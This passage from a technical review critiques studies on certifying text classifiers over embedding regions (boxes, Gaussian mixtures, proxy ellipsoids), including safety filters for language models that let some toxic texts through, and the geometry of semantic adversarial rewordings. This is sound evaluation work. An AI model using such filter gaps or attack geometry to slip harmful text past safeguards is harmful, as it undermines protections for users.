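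The box still fails verification after this cut. It contains (0.53, 0.46), which is very close to O4 and has a score of −0.01. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no verifier can certify the box if reworded versions of the excluded sentence stay inside it and the network labels them correctly. They also move the bound past the sentence by only e⁻¹⁰⁰. This is far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the new bound rounds to the sentence's own coordinate and leaves the sentence on the surface of the box.

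Their other method, clustering, uses k-means to group nearby sentences of a class and draws a box around each group. It works poorly for whole classes. One shrunken box around all the positive training sentences covered 50.91% of the robot rewordings and 37.13% of the medical ones, but ERAN could not certify it for either data set. With 250 clusters, ERAN certified 0.41% of the robot boxes and 4.08% of the medical ones, even though the medical clusters held only about four queries each.

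### Boxes compared with balls

Boxes around single sentences did much better. For the robot data, Casadio and colleagues built the boxes from word changes, such as deletions and changes of tense. For the medical data, they used sentences rewritten by Polyjuice. The table compares these boxes with cubes of ε = 0.05, both verified with Marabou.

| Data | Training of the head | Boxes certified | Cubes certified |
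|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Ordinary | 11.69% | 1.79% |
| Robot | Adversarial, on the word-change boxes | 45.12% | 12.17% |
| Robot | Adversarial, on the cubes | 41.93% | 18.46% |
| Medical | Ordinary | 61.57% | 37.96% |
| Medical | Adversarial, on the Polyjuice boxes | 82.24% | 57.45% |
| Medical | Adversarial, on the cubes | 66.22% | 62.57% |

The boxes covered 47.67% of the robot rewordings, compared with 38.47% for the cubes. On the medical data, the figures were 28.74% and 28.49%, a difference of 28 sentences out of 11,209. The medical boxes' advantage was therefore mainly in provability.

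If the certified regions again contain a typical share of the covered rewordings, certificates for the ordinary head protect about 5.6% of the robot rewordings with boxes and 0.7% with cubes. For the medical data, the estimates are 18% with boxes and 11% with cubes.

The advantage of the boxes depends on how the head was trained. On the medical data, it falls from 24 percentage points for the ordinary head to less than four for the head trained on cubes. Adding the Polyjuice sentences to the training data as ordinary examples made the result worse, with Marabou certifying only 38.22% of the Polyjuice boxes. Searching for errors throughout each region therefore helped, not the extra sentences.

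Casadio and colleagues argue that the boxes succeed because of their shape, since their average volume is similar to or larger than that of the cubes. But a few large boxes can dominate that average. Doubling every side of a 30-dimensional box multiplies its volume by about a billion, so doubling one of 989 equal boxes in this way would raise the average to about a million times the volume of the others. Most of the boxes could therefore be much smaller than the cubes, and part of their advantage may come from their smaller size. The median width of the boxes on each axis would show whether this is so.

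### Testing boxes on unfamiliar rewordings

A box always contains the rewordings used to build it, so coverage is informative only for rewordings that were not used. Casadio and colleagues generated a new test set for the comparison with cubes, but they used the same kinds of change. On the robot data, six of the eleven kinds in the test set were also used to build the boxes.

When a sentence is short, the test set is likely to repeat rewordings used to build the box. "Are you a robot?" has four words, so there are only four ways to delete one. If the box includes one of these versions, a random deletion in the test set has a one-in-four chance of producing the same string, which the box already covers. A cube doesn't have this advantage because its size does not depend on the rewordings.

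On the medical test set, the boxes covered hardly more than the cubes, which supports this explanation of the robot boxes' higher coverage. Polyjuice was only one of the dozen kinds of change listed for that set, so most of its rewordings were unlike those used to build the boxes.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues seem to have tested their boxes on the same rewordings they used to build them. They built the boxes from typos, word changes and Vicuna's paraphrases, and reported that certified medical boxes covered 70.6% of 15,530 rewordings. The number of rewordings generated for the boxes was also 15,530, and the two counts for the robot data match too, at 44,013. If the sets are the same, coverage should be close to the share of boxes certified, because each certified box covers the rewordings inside it. For one medical head, 58.71% of boxes were certified and coverage was 58.82%.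 For another, the figures were 70.61% and 70.05%. The 70.6% is therefore little evidence that the boxes would cover new sentences.

A short calculation shows how hard it is for a box to cover a new rewording. Suppose n rewordings build the box and one more comes from the same source. On any one axis, the new one has a chance of 2/(n + 1) of being the smallest or largest of all n + 1, which puts it outside the range of the others. It stays inside with probability

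(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With six rewordings, the chance that a new one falls inside the box on any one axis is 5/7, or 71%. If the 30 axes were independent, the chance of it falling inside on all of them would be (5/7)³⁰, or about 0.004%, and raising that to 50% would take about 87 rewordings per sentence. Real coordinates are correlated, and a neighbouring sentence's box may contain a rewording that the original's box misses, so actual coverage can be much higher. But coverage near 50% for boxes built from six rewordings is still a reason to check for repeats.

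A fairer test would use different kinds of rewording for the boxes and the test set. For instance, the boxes could come from typos and word changes, and the test set from paraphrases that two people have checked.

### Four verifiers on one set of boxes

The verifier can affect the result more than the choice between boxes and balls. Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the medical Polyjuice boxes, with the head that they had trained on those boxes:

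| Verifier | Region | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.10% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |

The same boxes and head gave results 59 percentage points apart with different verifiers. If one paper had verified the boxes with CORA and another the cubes with Marabou, they would have reported 29.10% for boxes and 57.45% for cubes, and readers would have concluded that cubes are easier to verify. With Marabou on both, the result for boxes is 25 points higher.

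The last row concerns zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all the points c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …, where c is its centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each λ lies between −1 and 1. Its sides can slant, so it can fit a group of points more closely than a box. Casadio and colleagues could test zonotopes only with CORA, because complete verifiers do not accept them directly. But the λ's range over a box, and the map from them to the embedding is linear, so it can be merged into the head's first layer in the same way as a rotation. This would let Marabou or αβ-CROWN verify zonotopes too.

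### Boxes around known toxic texts

Kezins and colleagues applied boxes to filters meant to stop harmful text from reaching or leaving a language model. They trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on a data set called AEGIS 2.0. They then ran 10,000 toxic texts from another data set, ToxiGen, through each filter and drew boxes around the vectors that the filter passes to its last layer.

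That layer is a linear head followed by a sigmoid, a function that turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The filter blocks a text if this number exceeds a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid increases with the score, comparing its value at the box's lowest-scoring corner with τ shows exactly whether the filter blocks every point in the box. The team tried a single rotated box for each filter and separate boxes around clusters found with the HDBSCAN algorithm. They also tried two thresholds. One gave the best balance of errors on 200 test texts, and the other was low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts among them. Every configuration contained a counterexample at both thresholds.

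This could mean that the filters let toxic texts through, or only that the boxes have corners that no text reaches. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a counterexample back into a prompt, but they offer other evidence that the filters miss toxic texts. Some of the 10,000 texts used to build the boxes scored far below the thresholds, with lows of 0.070 for BERT (threshold at least 0.13), 0.002 for GPT-2 (at least 0.15) and 0.003 for Llama (at least 0.80). One text that the filters let through was a list of insults against women.

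These failures are real if the data set's labels are correct, but finding them took no verification, only running the filters on the texts. They also settle the result for the single boxes in advance, because a box around all the texts contains the misclassified ones. (A cluster can leave out outliers, so the same does not automatically follow for the smaller boxes.)

The corners would probably have failed anyway, because hardly any filter could pass a test at the worst corner, which combines the most harmful extreme on every axis. On each axis, the most extreme of 10,000 normally distributed values lies nearly four standard deviations from the mean. If 768 uncorrelated axes contribute equally to the score, the worst corner scores more than 100 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest-scoring text would be about four below it.

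Checking the convex hull separates the two explanations exactly, because a linear head reaches its lowest score over a hull at one of the points used to build it. The filter therefore passes verification on the hull if and only if it blocks all the known texts. If it passes, any counterexample in the box lies outside the hull, in the space the box added. For a linear head, the difference between the lowest score in the box and the lowest score among the texts shows how much the box's corners lower the minimum.

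The boxes also contain harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues report that GPT-2's single box held 83% of new toxic texts, which they call recall, but its precision was only 56%. If precision has its usual meaning, the share of texts inside the box that are toxic, then about 65 of the 100 harmless test texts were inside. The paper instead defines it as the share of harmless texts left outside, which would put 44 inside. Either way, the property required the filter to block many harmless texts, so an accurate filter should fail it.

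Smaller boxes did not solve this. For GPT-2, clustering raised precision to about 65% but lowered recall to about 61%. For Llama, compared with a single box, clustering raised recall from 23% to at most 28% and lowered precision from 89% to about 64%. BERT's clustered boxes had a precision near 100%, so harmless texts do not explain its counterexamples.

The number of dimensions explains much of Llama's low recall, though the team attributes it to the way the model spreads toxic texts over a large region. In this test, 9,900 texts build the box, so a new text falls within its range on a given axis with probability 9,899/9,901. Over 768 independent axes, the number in the standard GPT-2, the expected recall is 86%, close to the measured 83%. Over Llama's 4,096 axes, it is 44%.

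### Gaussian mixtures

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the vectors of the toxic texts. The linear head turns each component into a normal distribution of scores, so the probability of a score above the threshold has a simple formula. The table compares that probability with the share of the 100 toxic test texts that each filter caught.

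| Filter | Test texts caught, balanced threshold | Mixture, balanced threshold | Mixture, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

A mixture avoids the corners because it gives them almost no probability. But the percentages describe the fitted distribution and are not proofs about any text. For Llama, the two measures are hard to reconcile. If 20% of toxic texts scored below Llama's threshold, the chance that 100 random ones all scored above it would be about 2 in 10 billion. Either the mixture fits poorly or the 100 test texts differ from the 10,000 used to fit it. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above the threshold would help show which.

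### Distances that depend on direction

A second encoder can also determine the region's shape. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study attackers who reword a text so that its embedding moves little under one encoder, the proxy, but far under the classifier's encoder. Their region contains all changes that move the proxy embedding by at most η. In the classifier's embedding space, this region is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where the classifier's embedding moves much more than the proxy's.

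Since texts are discrete, they describe small changes of wording by a vector u of continuous coordinates. Close to the original text, the classifier's embedding moves by about Ju and the proxy embedding by about Ku, where J and K are matrices of derivatives. The allowed changes satisfy uᵀBu ≤ η², with B = KᵀK. For a linear head with weights w, the largest change in score is

η√Σ, where Σ = wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw.

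The label can flip, in this linear approximation, exactly when η√Σ exceeds the absolute value of the score.

Suppose M3 allows two independent kinds of change, each moving the proxy embedding by one unit per unit of u. One moves the classifier's embedding by (1.5, −1.5) and the other by (0.3, 0.3). With weights of 1 and 1, the first leaves the score unchanged and the second changes it by 0.6, so √Σ = 0.6. M3's score is 0.18, so its label is safe up to η = 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. At η = 0.2, a cube would need ε of about 0.31 to cover the same changes, well above M3's maximal safe radius of 0.09. The head fails on that cube only at points these changes never produce.

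Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a more cautious test that does not depend on the direction of w. It uses λ*, the largest squared movement of the classifier's embedding per unit of squared proxy distance. In the example, λ* is 4.5, and the cautious test guarantees M3's label only up to η = 0.06, which is a fifth of the true limit.

The flip condition is exact for the linear approximation, but encoders are nonlinear, so for the original functions the paper requires an extra allowance for the approximation error. This allowance shrinks with the square of η, but computing it requires a bound on the encoder's curvature, which is hard to obtain for a transformer. Without that bound, the result is an estimate rather than a certificate.

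The budget η is also a radius and needs the same calibration as ε. If the proxy's embeddings have length 1, η = 0.30 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.955. Frias measured a similarity of 0.96 between instructions to withhold and to administer a drug, so if that encoder were the proxy, the region around one instruction would include its opposite. If a change of wording moves the classifier's embedding but not the proxy's, B has no inverse and the classifier's embedding can move without limit. The paper suggests removing such directions or adding a small constant to B, but either step can hide a change of meaning that the proxy missed.

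### Checking the new regions

Like balls, these regions can all be empty or contain texts of another class. The earlier checks still apply, but they must be run on texts that were not used to build the region.

| Region | Choices that determine its size | Check for emptiness | Check for wrong-class content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around one sentence | Rewordings, rotation, margin | Rewordings of kinds not used to build it | Small edits that change the label |
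| Box around a cluster | Number or minimum size of clusters | New sentences of the class | New sentences of other classes |
| Gaussian mixture | Number of components, density cut-off | New sentences above the cut-off | Sentences of other classes above the cut-off |
| Ellipsoid from a proxy | Proxy encoder, η, allowed directions | Rewordings within η of the original in the proxy | Label-changing edits within η in the proxy |

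Casadio and colleagues found other-class sentences in very few of their certified boxes, but they left out boxes where the proof failed. The GPT-2 filter shows how much higher the figure can be for an uncertified box.

The rotated box around M3 passes one check because it excludes O3 and O4, but it fails the other because it also excludes M1 and M2. The only collected texts inside it are M3 and the two rewordings used to build it. The box is 0.017 wide on one axis, so it may also miss many new rewordings of M3.
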